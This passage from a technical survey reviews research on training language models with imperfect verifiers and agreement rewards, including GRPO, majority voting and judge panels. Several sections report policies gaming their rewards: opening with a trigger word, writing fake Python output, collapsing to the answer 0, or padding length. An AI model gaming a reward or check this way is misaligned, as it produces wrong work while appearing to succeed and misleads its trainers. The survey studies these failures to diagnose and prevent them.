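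With the "Certainly" trigger, the policy learned to open with that word and then solve the problem much as before. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every response received a reward of 1. The advantages within each group were then zero, so learning stopped.

With the "python" trigger, the policy wrote Python-like code and made up the code's output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637. Accuracy collapsed even though the verifier still accepted every correct response, which meant J could never fall below zero.

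The simple theory doesn't account for this because it assumes the policy can simply choose the correct answer. A real policy chooses a method, and careful arithmetic initially gave the right answer only about a fifth of the time, whereas writing "python" always earned the reward, whatever the prompt.

Egashira and colleagues use a trigger's conditional advantage to measure whether it appears more in good or bad responses. They compute every response's advantage from the ground truth, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. They trained 51 more policies, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, and otherwise tended to become rarer.

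For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses, with a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy learned to repeat the prompt, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. That policy stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

Verifiers' initial error rates were poor predictors of how well the policy learned. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. It still produced worse policies, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. A third verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything and J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally.

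Whether a policy exploits an error also depends on how consistently the verifier makes it and whether the policy ever produces a response that triggers it. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only half the time, the policies no longer exploited the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so its run looked like one with a perfect verifier.

Using the exact checker on every tenth step was enough to keep training from plateauing, though progress was still delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the exact checker on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

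These errors were planted, but real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a solution. In another study, five of ten runs on the MATH dataset collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

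### Leaky test suites

Some systematic errors give the policy nothing to exploit. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time, but each wrong program usually passes the tests for only one task.

Zhang (2026) tested the effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the main analyses in advance. The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. In one condition it earned a reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and in the other for passing about 105 stricter tests per task. The conditions were otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps each. Zhang then used the stricter kind of test to score both sets of policies on 292 tasks they hadn't trained on.

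The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on the new tasks, the policies trained on the leaky tests were only 0.20 points behind, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points on that gap. This limit is within the 1.5-point margin Zhang set beforehand, so the result counts as a pass. However, these policies gained only about two points from training overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the benefit.

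Zhang could also predict which tasks would most often reward incorrect programs. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that went to such programs during training. On tasks that the audit flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the rewards for incorrect programs.

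A program can fail the stricter tests and still be correct, because those tests have faults too. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%.

The share of rewards going to these programs didn't grow during training. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, though one of those experiments was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. Zhang argues that the tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and didn't teach new ones. On the task with the largest persistent leak, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, and untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs.

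GRPO's arithmetic helps to explain this, because a correct program and a wrong one that passes get the same advantage when they are in the same group, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. All the positive advantages went to wrong programs only in groups where every accepted program was wrong, which were about 12% of the groups with any accepted program. There is also no equivalent of writing "python" that would work on all 250 tasks. The models were small and the tasks short, so larger policies with more room to search for shortcuts might behave differently.

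### Errors that cancel across prompts

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why errors specific to one prompt do so little harm when the reward is a majority vote. When the policy's most common answer to a prompt is wrong, this reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction on that prompt. But each training step sums the gradients from many prompts and applies the total to parameters that all prompts share.

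For prompt *i*, write *g*ᵢ for the gradient, meaning the change in parameters that its advantages call for. The batch update is the sum over all *B* prompts:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

Here *A* is the advantage of response *y* to prompt *x*, and π is the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives it. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the ground-truth update and a part at right angles to it:

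$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{truth}} + E_\perp$$

The number β is the shrinkage. It makes the step shorter, much like a lower learning rate. The vector *E*⊥ is the misdirection, and its relative size is *R* = ‖*E*⊥‖/‖*G*_truth‖. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

$$\cos = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R^2}}$$

For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, β was −0.055 and *R* was 0.428, which gives a cosine of 0.93. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, β was 0.020 and *R* was 0.239, which gives a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of about 14 degrees.

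Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add. If *B* vectors have root-mean-square length *s* and average pairwise alignment ρ, then

$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

The sum of 256 vectors of length 1 has length about 16 if their directions are unrelated and 256 if they all point the same way. An average cosine similarity of 0.02 between pairs gives a length of about 40, so a weak shared direction dominates the sum over a large batch.

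Now suppose a share ε of prompts have wrong labels. Write *s*ₑ and ρₑ for the size and alignment of the resulting errors at right angles to the ground-truth update, and *s*_g and ρ_g for the ground-truth gradients. Applying the same formula to both gives

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

The alignment ρₑ is the error coherence. The table gives the misdirection *R* when 30% of labels are wrong, errors and correct gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02.

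| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Shared errors (ρₑ = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Larger batches wash out unrelated errors, whatever their rate, but don't help with shared ones.

Random flips are the simplest case. Under the formula for the peer-corrected reward, errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct multiply the expected differences between rewards by J. If each reward is flipped with probability ε, J is 1 − 2ε. Flipping 20% of rewards therefore shrinks the expected update to 60% of its size without changing its direction.

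### Measuring the direction

Wilson and colleagues measured these updates on five models. They stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could compute the update for any reward from the same samples.

Even two ground-truth updates are not parallel when they come from different prompts, because most of each prompt's gradient is specific to that prompt. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between updates from different prompts was 0.842 for two ground-truth updates, 0.831 for two majority-vote updates, and 0.834 for one of each. Correcting for the differences between prompts gives a cosine of 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831) = 0.997, which estimates how closely the two kinds of update would align in an unlimited batch. Because this is a ratio of estimates, it can slightly exceed 1.

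| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| 10% flipped by a length rule | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| 20% flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| 30% flipped by a length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Length alone | not applicable | −0.415 |

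The length rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones. At a 20% error rate, it removed most of the agreement, while random flips at the same rate did not change the direction. The corrected cosine for majority voting was within the margin of error of 1 on all five models.

A wrong majority answer on a prompt also has little effect on the policy's output for that prompt. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in that output. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer. The majority-vote update still raised the expected ground-truth reward on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong answer.

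The reward model's cosine of 0.982 is slightly below 1, and its interval of 0.974 to 0.991 excludes 1. Its error coherence measured 0.054, higher than the length rule's 0.043, so coherence alone doesn't rank rewards by the harm they do. The harm also depends on the size of the errors, as the formula shows. A reward model's scores are on a different scale from 0-or-1 rewards, which may itself create an apparent shared error.

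These comparisons leave out prompts on which every response was correct or every response was wrong, because the ground-truth update is zero there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 prompts. Majority voting often still updates the policy on these prompts, including towards a popular wrong answer when no response is correct. With all 256 prompts included, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

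### The same direction, a different result

Two training runs can have updates that point the same way at every measured step and still produce different policies. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of mathematics problems, with 256 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. One run based its rewards on ground-truth labels and the other on majority votes. The table gives results on MATH-500 after 20 steps, where maj@64 is the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples.

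| Training reward | Gain in single-answer accuracy | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.747 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 0.772 |
| Ground truth | 26.2 points | 0.845 |

Majority voting produced about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64. It mostly taught the policy to give its most common answer more often. However, of 66 hard problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, 13 had a correct most common answer after training. None of the 66 was in the training run, so the improvement came from training on other prompts.

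Doubling the batch to 512 prompts didn't close the gap, so batch size alone doesn't explain it. Chance also seems unlikely, because after ten steps, with two runs per reward, the ground-truth runs led by 4.9 points in maj@64 on the hardest problems, while runs with the same reward differed by at most one point.

Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the ground truth. They therefore accumulated a little faster than pure noise over the nine steps measured. The prompts left out of the comparison may also contribute, but nobody has tested this.

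Other evidence suggests that prompt-specific errors hurt performance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Short runs with little misdirection don't rule out a later collapse.

### The consequence for verifier panels

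The implications for panels are inferred, because Wilson and colleagues tested only a single reward model, and Gupta and Joshi list methods for combining correlated judges as untested in reinforcement learning.

A wrong majority answer is usually specific to its problem. Confusing the quotient with the remainder in the 7^100 problem gives 3, and rewarding that answer has little effect on how the policy solves a geometry problem. A panel's mistakes are more likely to recur across problems. If its members score long responses too highly, they do so on nearly every prompt, and the policy learns to write longer responses. A panel could therefore label more responses correctly than the policy's own majority and still provide a worse reward.

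How much a shared bias hurts depends on whether the panel still accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones after the policy has learned to exploit the bias. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct long responses, 50% of correct short ones, 50% of wrong long ones and 10% of wrong short ones. If half the responses are long, whether or not they are correct, J is 0.4. A policy can raise its reward as much by making a short response long as by making a wrong one correct, and length is much easier to learn. Once every response is long, the verifier still accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so J is still 0.4 and the policy can keep learning. If the verifier instead accepted every long response, J would be zero at that point and learning would stop.

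A trainer with some labelled responses should therefore calculate J separately for long and short responses, and for responses with and without any other feature that the verifiers might favour. If J is near zero among responses with the feature, a plateau is likely. If those responses are also less often correct than the rest, collapse is the larger danger. The trainer can also check whether the rewards are too high for the longest responses on most labelled prompts or only on a few, since larger batches can't remove an error that recurs on most prompts.

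Panels may be less vulnerable than a single judge to phrases that trigger undeserved rewards. The "python" trigger stopped working when it was rewarded only half the time. If a phrase fools one verifier in five, averaging their votes makes the reward much smaller than it would be with that verifier alone. This protection disappears if the same phrase fools them all.

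## How agreement-trained policies compare with label-trained ones

The best way to judge an agreement reward is to train the same policy twice on the same prompts, once on agreement and once on ground-truth labels, and compare the gains. If the untrained policy's accuracy is *a*₀, the share of the label-trained gain that agreement recovers is

$$\text{share} = \frac{a_{\text{agreement}} - a_0}{a_{\text{labels}} - a_0}$$

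If accuracy rises from 50% to 58% with agreement training and to 60% with label training, agreement training achieves 80% of the gain from labels. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) allows this comparison by including a ground-truth run alongside runs trained on majority votes and on the policy's own confidence.

Agreement training can recover a large share of the gain from label training while recovering much less of the gain in skill. Suppose an untrained model often fails to put its answer in the expected format, and training with any sensible reward fixes this and adds 30 points. If better skills add another 6 points with label training but only 2 with agreement training, the share is 32/36, or 89%, although agreement training recovered only a third of the gain in skill. When the label-trained gain is small, noise can make the share almost any number.

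### Majority-vote training

Older self-training methods had a model generate solutions, then fine-tuned it on only the solutions that matched its majority answer. *TTRL*, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab released in April 2025, instead uses the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. It takes the vote over 64 responses to each question and trains on 32 of them with GRPO. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

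| Policy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The policies were trained on the test questions, without the answers, so these figures don't measure accuracy on new questions, but training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others. The trained policy's single answers were also more accurate than the untrained policy's majority vote, which one might expect to be the upper limit. This is partly because the votes become more accurate as the policy improves.

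The same study also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions with their correct answers. The learning curve from this training comes close to that of the agreement-trained model, but the comparison covers only one model and one benchmark, and the paper shows it only as a plot, so the gap can't be stated exactly.

The starting scores also look too low to be a fair measure of the models' ability. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its responses averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy was 71.2%. The untrained model probably rambled or failed to finish, and much of the gain may have come from learning to stop. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Wilson and colleagues also point out that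 Qwen models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness, so part of the gain may not depend on agreement.

*TTRL* also attributes its success on hard problems to rewards that are often right even when the majority answer, which serves as the label, is wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the rewards were right. A wrong response still gets the correct reward of 0 if it differs from a wrong majority answer, and wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up just 16.6% of responses.

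Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose 5 of 32 responses share the most common answer, which is wrong, one response is correct, and the other 26 give various wrong answers. The rewards are correct for those 26, or 81% of the responses. But GRPO gives each of the five rewarded wrong responses an advantage of +2.32, while the correct response gets −0.43. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can earn the reward and gain a larger share of the vote from round to round. It proposes using outside tools to check the answers.

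Other studies give exact figures for both kinds of training. In Wilson and colleagues' study, training on majority votes raised single-answer accuracy by about 90% as much as training on labels did. In Chen and colleagues' study, it raised accuracy by 74% to 83% as much, depending on which of the three policies was trained.

### Agreement among other models

Liu tested whether agreement among separately trained models is a better training signal than the policy's own majority answer. The policy wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Liu then fine-tuned it on up to two solutions per problem whose final answer matched the target, a method called filtered fine-tuning.

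The training target was the policy's own majority answer, the most common answer among three other models (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B), or the correct answer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Policy and target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, correct answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
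| 7B, own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B, other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B, correct answers | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, training on agreement among the other models recovered 82% of the label-trained gain for the smaller policy and 81% for the larger one. Training on the policy's own majority answer recovered 27% and 86%, respectively. Liu concludes that the other models' agreement matches or beats the policy's own on every benchmark at 7B, but in the table, the policy's own majority did slightly better on both MATH-500 and GPQA.

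These differences rest on very few problems. Every change on MATH-500 is a multiple of half a point, and the untrained 7B policy's score of 50.5% would be 252.5 correct answers out of 500. The figures fit a subset of 200 problems, and those in the other two columns fit subsets of 300 and 150. If these subsets were used, the other models lead by six problems at 1.5B and trail by one at 7B.

When two policies differ on 15% of 200 problems, the gap between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so even the three-point lead at 1.5B is weak evidence. Each target also had only one training run, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. The GSM8K column shows how noisy the results are. The 7B policy gained least from training on the correct answers, and by the formula above, training on the other models' agreement "recovered" 335% of that gain.

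Still, the pattern at 1.5B is plausible, because a weak policy's majority answer often repeats its mistakes, while a stronger policy's is already fairly reliable. But the other models were also larger than the 1.5B policy, and two of them specialise in mathematics. Answers from the best of them alone might have worked as well as their agreement, and Liu didn't test this.

The policy also needs room to improve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already solved 76% of the MATH-500 problems, and training on any of the three targets left its accuracy unchanged. When an agreement reward produces no gain, it is worth checking whether labels would have produced one.

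With filtered fine-tuning, the policy wrote all its training solutions before the first update, so it could not find and exploit mistakes in the target during training, as it could with reinforcement learning. Liu leaves reinforcement learning on the policy's current responses to future work.

### Training on Weaver's scores

In a 2025 Stanford course report, Saad-Falcon and Juravsky tried to train a policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the scores of a weighted panel. They used a small copy of Weaver that had learned from the panel's verdicts on responses by Llama-3.1-8B. They split MATH-500 into 372 training problems and 128 evaluation problems, and the policy wrote 256 solutions to each training problem.

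They then built two versions of the DPO pairs. One paired solutions from the top half of the scores for a problem with solutions from the bottom half, and the other used the top and bottom quarters. Each version had 8,928 pairs, 24 per problem. Training ran for about 1,100 steps, with an evaluation every 100 steps.

Neither version beat the starting model. An earlier passage in the report describes strong gains from training with GRPO and DPO, but the training section covers only the DPO runs and reports that they were unsuccessful.

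Saad-Falcon and Juravsky then checked the pairs against the true answers:

| Preferred solution | Rejected solution | Top and bottom halves | Top and bottom quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| wrong | right | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| right | right | 18.6% | 17.2% |
| wrong | wrong | 59.5% | 59.5% |

With the split into halves, about 1,255 pairs had a right solution ranked above a wrong one, 706 had the reverse, and the other 78% paired two right or two wrong solutions. The scores contained some information, since the verifier scored the right solution higher in 64% of the pairs that had exactly one, compared with 50% for random scores. The top half of the solutions had a higher share of correct ones than the full set on 67% of the problems and a lower share on 21%.

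The pairs of two wrong solutions may have done more harm than the reversed ones. They made up three in five of all pairs, and on each one DPO trained the policy to prefer one wrong solution to another. There were so many because the method took 24 pairs from every problem, including those the policy rarely solved. It could have avoided many of them by requiring the preferred solution to have a high estimated probability of being correct and the rejected one a low probability, and by skipping problems with no such pair.

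But label errors don't fully explain the failure. Compared with the split into halves, the split into quarters produced cleaner pairs, with 70% of the informative ones in the correct order, but training was less stable and reached a lower score. The verifier's switch from an 8B model's responses to a 1B model's is also unlikely to be the cause, because repeating the analysis on the larger model's responses gave similar results.

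The experiment did not include a run with true labels, so it can't establish that the verifier was at fault. With 372 problems, a 1B model and signs of overfitting in longer runs, DPO might have failed even on perfectly ordered pairs. With only 128 evaluation problems, a gain of two or three points would also have been hard to detect. Still, the result suggests that a score good enough for selection may not be good enough for training.

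*DecomposeRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to checking factual claims. Its policy trains on seven rewards, three of which need the true verdict. For unlabelled claims, it restores one of the three by using the policy's most common verdict as a pseudo-label. That reward therefore depends on the policy's agreement with itself, though other rewards also guide training.

### Agreement with one other model

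Majority voting needs answers that a program can match. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a reward that also works for open-ended responses. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the probability that a second model assigns to it. In the paper's example, a thoughtful answer has an average surprise (the negative of this logarithm) of 0.6 per token and an empty one has 3.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55% and 3%.

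If π_θ is the policy and π_φ the other model, the expected reward for a whole response is

$$E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\phi(y)] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi) - H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first term rewards the policy for staying close to the other model's distribution, and the second rewards it for producing less varied responses. Under these terms alone, the best policy would always give the other model's most probable response, whether or not that response is good. GRPO's penalty for drift limits this. In practice, Gorbett and Shirazi compare the rewards token by token across the group, so the formula is only a rough guide.

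Small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters were trained on prompts from a preference dataset, without using its preferences. The second model was Gemma 3n E4B. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared responses to 805 new prompts. Win rates count a tie as half a win, so 50% means the two policies are equally good.

| Starting model | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4% |
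| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 61.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5% |

With 805 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.8 points, so the gains for the two instruction-tuned models are barely distinguishable from zero. Some of the larger gains also depend little on the second model's knowledge. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a second model with random weights still gave a 55.8% win rate, compared with 70.0% for the best trained one. Rewarding the policy's own confidence gave 58.0%.

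The nearest thing to a label-trained policy in these tests is a version of OLMo-2-1B-SFT that had gone through DPO on preference data. Gorbett and Shirazi describe their method as matching it, but their policy won only 44.0% of the direct comparisons, more than three standard errors below even. The starting model had already won 40.8%, so training closed about a third of the gap. (The paper's table labels the 40.8% the other way round, but the improvement of 3.2 points that it lists fits only this reading.)

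The agreement-trained policy compares better with the DPO version when each faces a third model, Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. Agreement training raised the win rate from 31.0% to 36.2%, while DPO raised it to 37.6%, so agreement training achieved 79% of DPO's gain. A policy can evidently nearly match a label-trained one against a common opponent and still lose to it head to head. Since the labels here were preferences, these win rates don't measure correctness.

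### Cheap judges

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied how good a single judge has to be. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights, and the judge decides which criteria a response meets. On the medical questions, a response's reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first and third criteria earns (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375.

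In this paper, "agreement" means how closely a judge's verdicts match those of three frontier models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The F1 score in the table measures this, where 1 is a perfect match. The other columns give the trained policies' scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, averaged over the same three models. The table includes six of the 12 judges.

| Judge used for training | F1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
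|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Agreement with the frontier models was a poor predictor of which judge would work best. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B had the same F1, but one produced a strong policy and the other ruined all three policies. Agreement on a fixed set of responses doesn't determine how a judge's scores rank responses within a group, or what happens once the policy starts to exploit the judge's mistakes.

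Averaged over all three fields, using Gemma 4 26B as the judge gave the 8B policy 95% of the improvement it got from the best judge tested. Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing how well the policies trained with it scored, so someone choosing a judge before training might do worse. On HealthBench, the cheapest judge gave only 46% of the best judge's improvement.

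The title's claim has less support for the smaller policies, which the headline figures leave out. Eleven of the 12 judges improved the 8B policy's score on HealthBench, but only three of the 11 tested on the 1.7B policy improved its score. Nine of those 11 improved its score on the hard questions alone. The published weights imply that even with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the 1.7B policy's score on the other questions fell from about 0.42 to 0.37, though with only 40 such questions, the drop could be noise.

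None of these figures shows the gain as a share of what training on labels would achieve. Plesner and colleagues didn't train a policy on the frontier models' verdicts or on human ones, so they don't know how much room for improvement the best judge they tested had. The evaluation also relies on language models, which may share the training judges' biases. With every judge, average response length on the legal and financial questions rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. Longer answers may meet more criteria, or the judges may favour length itself.

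### The studies side by side

The table compares the shares of the label-trained gain. Where a study reports no share, it is worked out from the accuracies.

| Study | Source of agreement | Policy | Domain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TTRL* | policy's own majority | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, on the test questions | nearly all, from a plot |
| Wilson and colleagues | policy's own majority | Qwen3-4B-Base | mathematics | 90% for single answers, 26% for the majority of 64 |
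| Chen and colleagues | policy's own majority | three models, 1.7B to 7B | mathematics, code, general | 74% to 83% |
| Chen and colleagues | own majority plus proof check | same three models | same | 98% to 111% |
| Liu | policy's own majority | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | mathematics | 27% and 86% |
| Liu | three other models | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | mathematics | 82% and 81% |
| Saad-Falcon and Juravsky | small copy of a weighted panel | Llama-3.2-1B | mathematics | no gain, no label-trained run |
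| Gorbett and Shirazi | probability under one other model | OLMo-2-1B-SFT | open-ended instructions | 35% head to head, 79% against a third model |
| Plesner and colleagues | one judge | Qwen3-8B | medicine, law, finance | no label-trained run |

In mathematics, training a policy of 4B to 8B parameters on its own majority answer typically recovers 80% to 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy from training on labels. That leaves a panel of verifiers little room to do better, and it did not do better in the one direct comparison at this size. A panel is most promising when the policy is weak and its own majority is often wrong, or when the task has no short answers from which to take a majority, but these settings also have the least evidence.

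None of these studies trained a policy with GRPO on the weighted score of several verifiers and compared it with a label-trained one. A good test would train the same model on the same prompts with each of five rewards: ground truth, the weighted panel, the panel's plain average, the policy's own majority, and a random reward. Comparing the weighted panel with the plain average would show whether the weighting helps, and the random reward would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

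The test would also need more problems than most of these studies used. If training on labels adds 10 points of accuracy, the test has to detect a 2-point gap to tell whether training on agreement recovers 80% or all of that gain. If the two policies differ in correctness on 15% of problems, a 2-point gap is twice its standard error only with about 1,500 problems, three times as many as in MATH-500. This standard error reflects only the choice of problems, so each reward would also need several training runs to measure how much results vary between runs.

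## Detecting and stopping collapse during training

In a collapse, the policy's accuracy falls while its reward stays high or keeps rising. Any reward based on agreement carries this risk, because a policy can raise agreement by becoming more consistent without becoming more correct.

### How agreement rises without correctness

Take the 7^100 problem again, with a policy that gives the wrong answer, 3, 60% of the time and the right one, 9, otherwise. A majority-vote reward will usually pay for 3. He and colleagues work out where this leads. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives the majority answer with probability

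$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

so each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β). With β = 1, the probability of answering 3 rises from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% in three rounds, and accuracy falls from 40% to 3%. (A real training step covers only part of this distance.) Correctness doesn't appear in the formula. If the policy had started with a 60% chance of answering 9, the same arithmetic would have raised its accuracy to 97%.

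He et al. prove that a policy trained this way ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, provided the majority answer never changes and each step makes it more probable. They saw a similar result when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time with a reward for confidence. On 22 of 25 problems, training only made the policy more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

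*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) showed that long training on rewards from a model's own outputs can lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns reward without doing the task, and to a collapse in performance, according to Rahman, Shen and colleagues in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026).

### The policy that answered 0

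Rahman and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one problem involved making a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 from 100 g of water. The policy correctly calculated that this takes 0.2 moles of sucrose, or 68.4 g, but gave 0 as its final answer. Another problem involved finding the top speed of a wheel under a driving torque τ₀ and a friction torque equal to *k* times its speed. The policy derived the correct expression, τ₀/*k*, but again answered 0. Every sampled response agreed, so every one earned the full reward.

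The theorem from He and colleagues doesn't predict this, since 0 can hardly have been the most common initial answer to most of these problems. The theorem treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the policy's parameters. Giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to produce agreement, and if answering 0 is rewarded on a few prompts, the habit can presumably spread to the rest.

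GRPO also cannot recover from the collapse through the reward, because equal rewards provide no learning signal. Only the penalty for drift from the original model still counteracts the collapse, and its coefficient in this study was just 0.001.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had already pointed out that a model could earn high rewards under majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. The paper's alternative reward uses the reasoning as well as the answer. After each step of a response, the method measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer in the group, and it rewards responses whose steps consistently favour their own answer. The sucrose response would score badly as long as some other response still answered 68.4. Once all the responses answer 0, this reward has no rival answer to compare with and can't detect the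 problem either.

### Which policies learn from weak rewards

Rahman and colleagues studied why some policies improve under poor supervision and others don't. They used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, keeping only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. They weakened the supervision by training on as few as eight problems, giving a share of the problems wrong labels, or using no labels.

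Their explanation centres on saturation, the step at which the training reward first reaches 99% of its maximum. The table shows runs on eight mathematics problems, with gains up to saturation given in percentage points. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 difficult science questions.

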